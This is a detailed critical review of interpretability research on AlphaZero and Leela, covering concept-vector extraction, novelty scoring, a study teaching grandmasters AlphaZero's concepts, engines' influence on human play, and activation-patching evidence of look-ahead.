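Layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, has 16,384 activations, but a preferred line of ten moves would give at most about 60 comparisons. With so few constraints on so many unknowns, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, so finding one is almost no evidence that it represents anything. Schut and colleagues expect many of their candidates to be known concepts or to apply to just one position.

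A vector could also fit because it represents only roughly how good a position is for AlphaZero. The value head reads the activations of the last main layer, so those activations probably contain such a direction. AlphaZero chooses lines that lead to good positions, so this direction would satisfy almost all of the inequalities, and the optimisation does not exclude it.

One response is to fit many positions at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) borrows the comparison between optimal and suboptimal lines, but trains a sparse autoencoder instead of solving a separate problem for each concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its input here is the activations for the starting position joined to those for a later position from either the optimal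 line or a suboptimal one.

The dictionary has two parts, c for common features and d for differentiating ones, and training adds this penalty:

average of ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The penalty on a common feature is the difference between its values in the two lines, so equal values add nothing, while 0.7 and 0.2 add 0.5. The penalty on a differentiating feature is the product of its values, so a feature active in only one line adds nothing, while values of 0.8 and 0.5 add 0.4. The common features should therefore describe the starting position, and the differentiating features what each plan adds to it. Because the same features must work across the whole training set, it is harder for one to fit a single position by accident. The penalty has no term for novelty, however, so a differentiating feature may well represent a concept that club players already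 know.

### Checks on labelled concepts

Schut and colleagues also tested their optimisation on concepts that already have names. They found a vector using one set of labelled examples, then measured how often its inequalities held on examples they had kept back. The inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts about pieces, 92% for the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of positions sorted by strategic theme) and 76% for the terms of Stockfish's evaluation.

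The result for pieces is the least informative, because the network's input already marks where every piece stands. The strategic themes are a more serious test. If each case compares a position that has the concept with one that lacks it, an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, so 76% for the Stockfish terms is better than chance but still wrong in about a quarter of cases. The printed inequality also counts ties as successes. A sparse vector uses only a few activations, and if those are all zero in both positions, the inequality holds even though the vector doesn't distinguish the positions.

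As with probes, a vector may pass these checks even if the network never uses the concept it tracks. Schut and colleagues therefore also tried concept amplification. They added more of the concept vector to the network's activations and looked at how this affected its choice of moves. They take the results as support for the vectors.

Amplification intervenes on the network, so it can provide evidence about whether AlphaZero uses a concept, which a probe can't. Schut and colleagues amplified only labelled concepts from the Strategic Test Suite. Their results make the method more credible in general, but they don't show that any of the supposedly new concept vectors affects AlphaZero's play.

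### Positions that AlphaZero learned late

An idea that people lack is probably hard, and AlphaZero probably learned it late in training. To focus on such ideas, Schut and colleagues compared two late versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. They began their search for new concepts with positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policies prefer different moves.

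This method takes little computation to find positions where the last part of training made a difference. It will also pick up positions with two equally good moves, where the policy may have drifted from one to the other for no particular reason. McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs settled on different but probably equal moves in the Ruy Lopez, which shows that a network can strongly prefer one of two similarly good moves. Discarding lines with similar values should remove some of these cases.

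### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The next filter tests whether a concept is useful to a network that doesn't have it yet. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collect prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept. They run MCTS on a set of positions, take a preferred and an inferior line from each, and keep the positions where the vector satisfies all its inequalities. They then randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

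The teacher is AlphaZero's network. The student has to understand chess without knowing the concept, so Schut and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint from AlphaZero's own training. They measure what they call overlap, the share of test prototypes on which student and teacher agree about the best move, and choose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. The student then trains to reduce

the sum of KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)) over the training prototypes x

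where π is the policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Afterwards they measure the overlap on the test prototypes again. The student hasn't trained on these positions, so it can't improve by memorising answers.

A weaker network would learn something from a stronger one on almost any positions, so as a control, Schut and colleagues also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The target was again the teacher's policy, and they tested on both prototypes and random positions. In the examples they plot, where the student is the checkpoint after 16,000 training iterations, training on prototypes led to much better results on new prototypes than training on random positions did. After 50 passes through a small training set, the student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations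 of self-play.

Training on prototypes also improved results on the random positions more than training on random positions did. This is surprising if the prototypes teach one specific idea, and suggests that they are partly just better training material, perhaps because they are harder or their best moves are clearer. A stricter control would train the student on prototypes of a different concept, matched for difficulty, or on positions selected by a random vector. The journal version states that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but none of the four conditions it plots uses one.

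The random positions offer some protection against the "good for me" direction. Almost any position would be a prototype of it, so training on its prototypes should be no better than training on random positions.

This stage removes 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement for a student with an overlap below 0.2, so many vectors may have failed because even early checkpoints already played their prototypes well enough. Each surviving concept is one that some earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. However, this student is easy to teach because it has the same architecture as the teacher and would have become the teacher with further self-play. This stage therefore doesn't show whether a person could learn the same concept from the same positions, which Schut and colleagues later tested with four grandmasters.

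### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

To find out whether a concept is new to people, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, and ran them all through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they put the activations into two tables, one for each set of games, with one row per position. They then computed each table's rank, which is the number of independent directions its rows span. If every row is a combination of the same ten patterns, the rank is at most 10, no matter how many rows there are. They treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in the games.

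| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, about 5% more. At the policy layer the difference is 227, or 3.5%. Schut and colleagues read this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games don't, and they search for new concepts in these two layers.

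Each set may have directions that the other lacks, so the AlphaZero set's higher rank doesn't mean that it contains every direction in the human set plus 412 more. The table also gives only one figure for each set, so it doesn't show how much the rank varies between two samples of human games.

Schut and colleagues consider whether AlphaZero's games might contain more varied positions, perhaps because they last longer. They reply that the raw input has slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games, so the difference must come from something else. But the rank of the input is a poor measure of variety, which weakens this reply. Suppose a position consists of two yes-or-no facts. In human games exactly one is true, so the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). AlphaZero's games also include (1, 1). The input has rank 2 in both sets. Now suppose the network has one activation for each fact and a third that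 is on only when both are true. Its activations have rank 2 for the human games and rank 3 for AlphaZero's, even though the only difference is one unusual combination of familiar facts.

### The novelty score

The ranks describe whole sets of games. To score a single concept vector, Schut and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to each table. This produces a list of perpendicular directions, normally ordered so that those accounting for most of the activations come first. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from k of the human directions, and separately from k of AlphaZero's, and subtract one error from the other:

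novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

Each sum runs over k directions, and β and γ are the best-fitting coefficients. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept vector more accurately than those from human games. Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's first direction is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human error is 0.8² = 0.64 and AlphaZero's is 0.6² = 0.36, so the score is 0.28. With k = 2, both sets reconstruct the vector exactly, so the score is zero.

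Using every available direction would favour AlphaZero's set, which has more of them. Schut and colleagues therefore use the same number of directions, k, from each set, try a range of values for k, and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's error is lower at every value. This removes 27.1% of the concepts that passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

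The printed formula contains an error in both versions. It takes its directions from a matrix whose columns have 17,184 entries, one per position, but a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries, one per activation, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The decomposition also gives directions of the right length, and Schut and colleagues presumably used those.

If the directions are ordered by prominence, as is usual, a small k covers only the top few. A concept can then score as novel because it is prominent in AlphaZero's games and rare in human ones, even if people do use it. The candidates also come from lines that AlphaZero found in its own games, which could bias the comparison towards AlphaZero's directions. Scoring vectors for ideas that people certainly have, such as king safety, would indicate how often a familiar concept passes as novel.

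### The argument over "novel"

Both sides of the comparison consist of AlphaZero's activations, so the human set shows how the network represents positions that grandmasters reached, not what grandmasters understand. A player may understand an idea but rarely use it, because opponents avoid it or because the calculation is too risky under time pressure. The idea could then score as novel even though humans know it. Human games also contain many positions that arose by accident. If some of them express an idea that nobody has noticed, the human directions will cover it and the filter may discard it.

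Whether a concept counts as new also depends on when people played the games used for comparison. Players have studied AlphaZero's games closely since DeepMind published a selection of them, and the journal version cites early work on whether they have adopted its ideas. A concept might well be new relative to grandmaster games from 2015 but not to games from 2025.

Schut and colleagues point out that any complex new concept will probably be related to general ones that players already know, such as sacrificing material for long-term compensation, and that describing it in words will make it sound familiar. They think it can still be new if it applies those ideas to particular arrangements of pieces where people would normally play differently. They introduced the score to avoid settling such cases by judgement.

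They also define superhuman knowledge broadly, to include both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. By that definition, the unusual combination in the two-fact example could count as a discovery. It will seem less impressive to someone who expects a new concept to be like the first recognition of a pin or a passed pawn.

One of the paper's analyses gives some support to the recombination reading. It fits a graph linking a discovered concept to labelled human ones, with connections that reflect how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The discovered concept had positive links to White's space and to recaptures, both of which are explained in beginners' books. These links give a rough idea of what the vector represents.

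The score therefore supports only the claim that these vectors fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit grandmasters' games. It doesn't establish that people lack the concepts. Scoring the vectors still seems a sensible way to choose candidates, and it takes much less effort than asking a world champion about each one.

Other researchers use human performance as the test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws on a 1988 distinction by Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, between three kinds of learner. A weak learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches it to a person, who then performs measurably better than they could have by studying the data alone. AlphaZero's concept vectors aren't expressed in symbols, so people can learn what they contain only from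 example positions.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy can change human culture only if people can recognise that it is better, learn it and pass it on. It cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a failure because its superhuman results haven't yet given scientists new intuitions. It contrasts this with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose play has given people new intuitions. Much of that influence came from people studying the games by eye, so it doesn't show that people can learn from the extracted vectors. Testing that requires showing the prototypes to strong players and measuring whether they find more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards.

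## Can grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

To find out whether people can learn the extracted concepts, Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters before and after they studied AlphaZero's analysis of a few positions per concept.

One player was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. All four have held a world championship title of some kind. Schut and colleagues keep the individual results anonymous, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik also co-authored the probing study by McGrath and colleagues.

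### Two tests with an hour of study in between

In the first test, three of the players received 12 puzzles each, four for each of three concepts. The fourth player received 16 puzzles covering four concepts. Each puzzle was a prototype of a concept, and the player had to choose a move and write down their thinking. The players then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and lines from its search. Finally, they took a second test with new positions for the same concepts.

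Chess coaches teach in much the same way, by giving pupils a set of puzzles on one theme. But Schut and colleagues didn't tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept or describe the concepts, so the players had to work out both themselves. The researchers left out verbal explanations because a poor one could have interfered with learning.

The grandmasters worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour for the study phase. For a set of 12 puzzles, that comes to ten minutes per test position and five minutes for each of AlphaZero's solutions.

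Each player had a different set of concepts, so Schut and colleagues could test 13 in total, but only one player tried each concept. If a player failed to improve on a concept, we can't tell whether it was hard to learn or another grandmaster would have understood it immediately.

According to the 2025 journal version, the researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests, so the second test was not systematically easier. But each test had only four puzzles per concept, so chance could easily have made one set easier.

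According to the preprint, a player who chose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason got no credit. This makes the test stricter than counting matching moves, but it also makes the scores depend on how someone interpreted the players' written comments.

### The scores

The preprint gives the results as percentages, and the journal version gives the number of puzzles solved. The percentages and totals below are calculated from the journal version's counts.

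| Grandmaster | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's second score differs between the two versions. The preprint gives 44%, which fits 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but lists an improvement of 6 percentage points, which is correct only if there were 16 puzzles. Either way, this player solved just one more puzzle than before.

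All four players improved. The first player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved, but the other three players' score still rose from 33% to 49%.

If we treat the 103 answers as independent trials, the overall gain of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 points. The answers aren't fully independent, because each person solved several puzzles and groups of puzzles share a concept, so the interval is only a rough guide. The improvement probably isn't pure luck, but it could be anywhere from slight to very large.

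Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant.

The average is correct (11 puzzles divided by 13 concepts), but the standard error seems too small. Because scores can only change by whole puzzles, the least varied set of changes that fits the reported results has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Its standard error is about 0.32 by the usual formula, and any other set that fits would have a larger one.

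With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.02. If the standard error were 0.12, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence. A sign test, which only compares the 8 concepts that improved with the 2 that got worse, gives a p-value of about 0.11. So the evidence is moderate, and weaker than it looks from the printed figures. Schut and colleagues say that with so few participants, the study "should only be seen as a proof of concept".

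### Provoking a pawn move

One concept that Schut and colleagues consider learnable includes a puzzle in which White has to choose a 9th move. The grandmaster played 9. Be3, which develops a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9. Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9... h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

This looks like a waste of time, but White loses nothing. After 9. Bg5 h6 10. Be3, it is Black's turn, just as it is after 9. Be3. The only difference between the two positions is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. AlphaZero's analysis contains a line where that difference decides the game. After 10. Be3, Black castles on the king's side, and play continues:

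11\. Nxd4 exd4 12. Qxd4 Ng4 13. hxg4 Bxd4 14. Bxd4

Black's knight moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on White's queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White recaptures. Since move 12, White has given up a queen (nine points) and received a knight, a bishop and a pawn (seven points).

White continues to develop pieces without immediately winning the material back. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. Without that pawn, White would be lost. The Lichess blogger also finds White ahead with the pawn on h6 and Black much better without it.

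The blogger gives a simpler reason for 9. Bg5. After 9. Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push a pawn to f5, with a good position. With a black pawn already on h6, the push to f5 is less effective. A grandmaster could choose 9. Bg5 for this reason without noticing the queen sacrifice. The scoring took the player's reasoning into account, so someone would have had to decide whether this reason was good enough.

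In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21. Qd2. Its main line continues for another 22 moves, counting both sides. On move 26, White pushes a pawn to b4, in front of the white king on b1, and lets Black capture it with check. A rook that had moved to h3 then crosses to a3 to join an attack on the queenside. After studying this line, the grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a black knight from going to e4, protects f4 and prepares the push to b4, which they called "not natural".

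The grandmaster missed the move in both puzzles. The evidence of learning is that this player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first test and two of four new ones in the second. This could easily be chance. A player who always had a 36% chance of solving a puzzle, the average over both tests, would on average go from no correct answers to two or more on about one concept in thirteen.

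### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar places

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players already know the elements of this concept, such as provoking a weakness, from other contexts, but they consider it new to combine them in such positions. In both puzzles, White makes a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice.

Schut and colleagues wrote that description, because AlphaZero provides only a vector and a set of moves. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two examples have in common, or why they form a concept of their own. This makes it hard to say what the grandmaster should have learned. Many coaches have advised players to look for quiet moves that prepare a sacrifice. If the concept is more specific than that, nobody has put it into words, including the player who improved.

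The players did find the ideas interesting. Their comments include "clever", "something new" and, after seeing AlphaZero's solution, "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Comments from players this strong are some evidence that a move is unusual, but weaker evidence that the concept behind it is new, since even a well-known idea can produce a surprising move.

The preprint also describes a concept involving trading material for space that the grandmaster did not learn. Space is the area that a player's pawns secure for the other pieces to move in. Players can count material exactly, but an advantage in space may take twenty moves to make a difference, so it's hard to calculate whether such a trade is worthwhile. That might be why the grandmaster didn't learn the concept. But the concept behind 9. Bg5 also involves giving up material for a long-term advantage, so the difficulty of judging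 such trades can't be the whole explanation.

Schut and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in puzzle difficulty, to some concepts being harder to teach, and to factors such as overthinking. With one player and eight puzzles per concept, the study is too small to distinguish these explanations from one another or from chance.

Schut and colleagues also suggest why AlphaZero and people choose different moves. People learn which ideas usually matter in each kind of position and tend not to consider others. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only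 plan that keeps White's advantage.

They also suggest that people play a different kind of game. AlphaZero learned to find the best move against perfect replies, while a grandmaster may prefer a move that sets problems for an opponent who is tired or short of time. If so, some of the "wrong" answers in the first test might be sensible practical choices by players who understood the position.

### Learning the concept or learning the test

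The study had no control group. Every player studied prototypes of the same concepts that appeared in their second test, so we don't know how much they would have improved after an hour studying other difficult positions with strong solutions. Schut and colleagues included such a comparison when they taught the earlier AlphaZero network, but the journal version didn't add one for people.

Suppose, for example, that each puzzle has four plausible moves, two quiet and two aggressive, and AlphaZero always chooses a quiet one. A player who guesses at random among the four scores 25%. After studying a dozen solutions, the player notices this pattern and starts guessing between the two quiet moves. The score rises to 50%, close to the real increase from 25% to 47%, although the player has learned nothing about any particular concept.

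Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players do this all the time and should be less susceptible to priming than weaker players. This is reasonable but incomplete. A grandmaster in a normal game doesn't know whether the position contains a surprising move, and most positions don't. After the study phase, the players had good reason to expect one in every puzzle. They also knew that the aim was to find AlphaZero's move, which may differ from the move they would play against a human opponent.

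The second test would reward this general lesson because all the puzzles were prototypes. It contained no positions that resemble a prototype but where the natural move is best, so it couldn't measure whether players knew when a concept doesn't apply, as someone who understands it should. A player who became suspicious of natural moves could do better on this test and worse in tournament games.

A better-controlled experiment wouldn't need more grandmasters. Each player could take tests on three concepts but study solutions for only two. If scores on the third concept rose just as much, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style or about the test. If scores rose only on the two concepts they had studied, that would be much better evidence that the concept vectors represent separate ideas that people can learn.

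The Lichess blogger has a different objection, which is that people often recognise a concept in a position but reject the right move because they overlook something later in the line. Choosing between several ideas can also be harder than finding them. A grandmaster who misses AlphaZero's move might therefore know the concept but calculate less well than AlphaZero. In the line above, the queen sacrifice on move 13 comes eight moves after 9. Bg5, counting both sides, and a player who doesn't see it misses one of the main reasons to play 9. Bg5.

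This seems a good explanation for many of the mistakes in the first test, and it weakens the claim that these mistakes reveal gaps in human knowledge. It explains the improvement less well, because an hour of study is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate noticeably better. If the improvement is real, the players probably learned which moves to spend more time on. They could have learned this from a specific concept or from the general lesson that the best move would be strange.

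Schut and colleagues call for a larger study and suggest that players might learn more if they had unlimited time or could play out their rejected moves against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with them. In the study phase, the players saw only the lines they were given, which may not have included a refutation of the move they had chosen.

### AlphaZero's move as the right answer

All the scores count AlphaZero's move as the only correct one, so a player who chooses an equally good move gets no credit. Treating AlphaZero's move as correct is usually safe because it is much stronger than any human, but it may still be wrong in some positions.

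The clearest examples come from Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. It won most of its games by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo treated a large, endangered group of stones as safe. A strong amateur then used the same strategy to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The preprint by Schut and colleagues cites related research by Lan and colleagues (2022) on adversarial changes to positions that mislead AlphaZero-style programs.

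Mistakes this serious are unlikely in the grandmasters' puzzles, which didn't come from an adversary looking for weaknesses. Smaller mistakes are possible, because the search for new concepts began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and its judgement of them had changed only recently.

The journal version includes all the prototypes from the experiment in its supporting information, so anyone can check the solutions with a modern engine. But the players' individual answers are private, so outsiders could not recalculate the scores if some puzzles turned out to have two good solutions.

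### What people have learned from engines on their own

Studies of players who train with neural-network engines are relevant to whether experts can learn from a superhuman program, though they don't test the concept vectors. The evidence is better for Go than for chess.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises three studies of Go. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning engine became available in 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

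A study by Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment in which Go players with access to the new engine improved, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, showed no significant improvement. The grandmaster study lacks this kind of comparison. The comparison is imperfect because military service may also leave less time for practice, but it makes it much more likely that the engine caused the improvement.

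Shin and colleagues (2023) found that after these engines arrived, moves that departed from earlier play became more common and tended to be better. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes the change between 2018 and 2021 as a remarkable increase in opening innovation. If players were using the engines only to correct blunders, we wouldn't expect so many new moves.

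Some of this may still be memorisation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) cites a comparison of three centuries of human Go games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Human moves had been slowly converging with the program's choices long before such programs existed, but agreement rose steeply from 2017. The rise is consistent with players copying the program's solutions and passing them on. A professional can memorise an opening from an engine and play it well for ten moves without understanding why it works. A study that measures agreement with engines would count all ten moves as improvement.

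Chess players report that neural-network engines have had a large influence. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had greatly changed his playing style. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Joshua Doknjas argues that these engines have changed opening theory and ideas about the middlegame, most visibly among elite players, who prepare with them.

In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's arrival as an external shock to the chess world. They claim to have the first causal evidence that an AI that learned without human examples has affected how people produce ideas. Schut and colleagues are more cautious about this research, and write only that it raises preliminary questions about whether players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas.

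Bilalić and colleagues found no clear effect of neural-network engines on the quality of elite play. They compared more than 11.6 million decisions by top players, including the top 20 in the world from 1985 to 2021, with the recommendations of strong engines. Quality improved steadily over the period, without a jump when neural-network engines appeared. According to their abstract, these engines have "not significantly impacted the best players – at least, not yet". This seems to conflict with their introduction, which says that elite players improved markedly in the late 2010s, but the abstract presents the lack of an effect as a surprising finding.

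The data end in 2021, which leaves little time for an effect to appear. DeepMind released only ten AlphaZero games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. Leela brought the same technology to ordinary users in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. The best players also made few mistakes to begin with, so any improvement would be small and hard to detect.

The result is also compatible with what Carlsen said about his own play. Comparing moves with an engine's recommendations measures how good the moves are, not the ideas behind them. A player who starts pushing the h-pawn or sacrificing material because AlphaZero does may be replacing old moves with new ones that are about equally strong.

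## Evidence from interventions that Leela uses future moves

In AlphaZero's network, McGrath and colleagues found only indirect signs of look-ahead, such as activations that reflected an imminent queen capture. Jenner and colleagues tested directly whether Leela's T82 network uses future moves to choose its current move. They called their results an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in their June 2024 preprint and "clear evidence" in the version published at NeurIPS later that year.

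The interventions were based on a guess about where the network would store a future move. Since the policy head scores a move from its source and target squares, earlier layers might also store information about the move on those squares, even when it is still two turns away. In the running example (1. Ng6+ hxg6 2. Rh4#), the future move is the rook's move from d4 to h4, so those are the squares to examine. This is a good hypothesis to test because it specifies one or two of the 64 squares in advance.

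### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. People, too, judge many positions without calculating. To find positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail, they took 900,000 puzzles from Lichess's public collection, which a program generates from human games. In each puzzle only one move keeps the player's advantage, and Lichess supplies the principal variation. Every puzzle they used has a principal variation of at least three moves.

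They then filtered the puzzles with a second network, Little Demon 2, a small convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent of T82's number. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's own moves in the principal variation at most 10% probability, so that every one was hard to find, and T82 gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because without a predictable reply there would be no single 3rd move to look for.

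About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others dropped out because the small network could solve them.

T82 processes each position in a line separately, so the second filter shows only that T82 would play Rh4 once Black had captured on g6. The experiments have to establish whether Rh4 has any influence on the choice of Ng6.

The researchers used only puzzles that T82 solves because they then know which continuation to look for inside the network. When T82 fails, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations. This choice limits their results to successes, but Sandmann and colleagues later ran the same tests on puzzles that T82 gets wrong and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects, so selecting solved puzzles doesn't by itself explain the patterns.

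The paper states that the researchers set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results of the experiments. But in a post about the work, lead author Erik Jenner recalls that they first used ordinary tactics puzzles, where the results were promising but noisy and the effects often small. Discarding the puzzles that the small network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". So even if the cutoffs were untuned, the researchers decided to filter after seeing weaker results without it. That is a sensible way to find a mechanism, but it means that the average effects can't be generalized to all chess puzzles, let alone to whole games.

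The filters raised the share of puzzles whose 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%. In most of these puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the running example. Sacrifices are probably hard for the small network, which would explain why so many passed the filters. Jenner and colleagues report that nearly all their effects are weaker when the two target squares differ, so a set with the original mix of puzzles would give lower averages. They suggest this difference could arise because sacrifices are more important for the network, or because some of the components they identified specialise in them.

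### How activation patching works

Activation patching needs both the original puzzle and a copy with one small change that spoils the solution. If the change is too large, nearly all the network's activations will differ, and the experiment won't single out any part of the network. If the change spoils the solution in an obvious way, such as letting an enemy pawn guard g6, the experiment will mostly find the parts of the network that handle obvious threats.

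Jenner and colleagues automated the choice. For each puzzle, a program lists every position it can make by adding one pawn of either colour, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. This usually gives a few hundred legal candidates. The program then applies these tests:

- T82's probability for the original solution must fall below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move must not fall by more than 0.2.
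- T82's value output must not improve by more than 0.1 (measured as the probability of a win minus that of a loss), because then the alteration has probably just created some other very good move, such as capturing a queen.

The program picks the passing candidate that changes the small network's policy least. This alteration affects T82 but barely affects the small network.

In the running example, the alteration is presumably an extra pawn on h6, between the black king on h8 and the square h4. White can still sacrifice the knight and Black can still take it, but a rook on h4 would no longer give check. A network that judged Ng6 only by its immediate surroundings could easily miss this.

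To patch the network, the researchers first run T82 on the altered position and save its activations. They then run it on the original position, but at one layer they replace the 768 numbers for one square with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers record how far the log odds of the correct move fall. Doing this for each square and layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 patched runs per puzzle.

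T82 gives the solution a probability of at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the altered one, a difference of at least 2.2 in log odds. Replacing the activations on all 64 squares at once would produce the altered position's output, and so the whole of that drop. Some drop is therefore certain to appear somewhere, and the experiment can show which squares carry the difference at each layer.

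Only the middle layers can provide evidence about look-ahead, because the architecture already explains the results in the first and last layers. Only the altered square differs in the input, so in early layers it has to account for the whole effect. In late layers, the target square of the first move must matter a lot, because the policy head takes the move's score from that square.

### The target square of the 3rd move

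In the middle layers, the most important square is often where the player's next piece will land. In the running example, the largest effect is on h6 in an early layer, on h4 in a middle layer and on g6 in a late one. We would expect this order if the network first computes that something on h6 would interfere with a rook on h4, then uses this to evaluate the sacrifice on g6. Attention can connect any two squares directly, so the design doesn't force information about h6 to pass through h4.

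Across the whole set, patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, with a margin of 0.04 (two standard errors). For a move that starts at 50%, the log odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Subtracting 1.88 gives −1.88, and converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

so the probability falls from 50% to 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% only to about 58%, and the network would still play it. Since every solution in the set starts at 50% or more, the fall to 13% is close to the worst case for an average-sized effect.

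For comparison, Jenner and colleagues looked at the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. They took the largest effect among these squares in each puzzle and averaged these maxima. The average in layer 10 is 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The 3rd move's target has more than three times this effect, even though it is a single square fixed in advance, while the best of the 61 is picked after the fact in every puzzle.

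The 3rd move's target square might matter for some ordinary reason, such as holding the opponent's queen or lying next to the king. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast about risks from AI (Filan, 2024), Jenner said the comparison makes such explanations unlikely. Filan asked him how large an effect should convince a reader. Jenner answered that the effects tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles in the filtered set show practically none. He said the researchers had looked at some of these by hand and could explain many of them, but that readers might reasonably not be persuaded by that.

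The choice of alterations also affects the size of the result. An alteration that barely changes the small network's output often leaves the first move looking fine but spoils the follow-up. Information about it is therefore likely to be relevant to the follow-up's target square. The selection used only the two networks' outputs, so it could not have determined where T82 stores this information. But 1.88 measures how much that square matters for one kind of change to the position, and another kind might give a different figure.

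The source squares of moves matter much less than the target squares, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The squares of the 2nd move, Black's reply, also matter little. This is hard to explain too, because a person calculating the line would have to consider that reply before reaching the rook move.

When the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square, patching can't separate their effects, so Jenner and colleagues looked at the puzzles where the two squares differ. In those puzzles, the 2nd move's target counts as one of the "other" squares, and even the largest effect among these squares in each puzzle stays small. So the overlap in target squares isn't masking an important role for the 2nd move.

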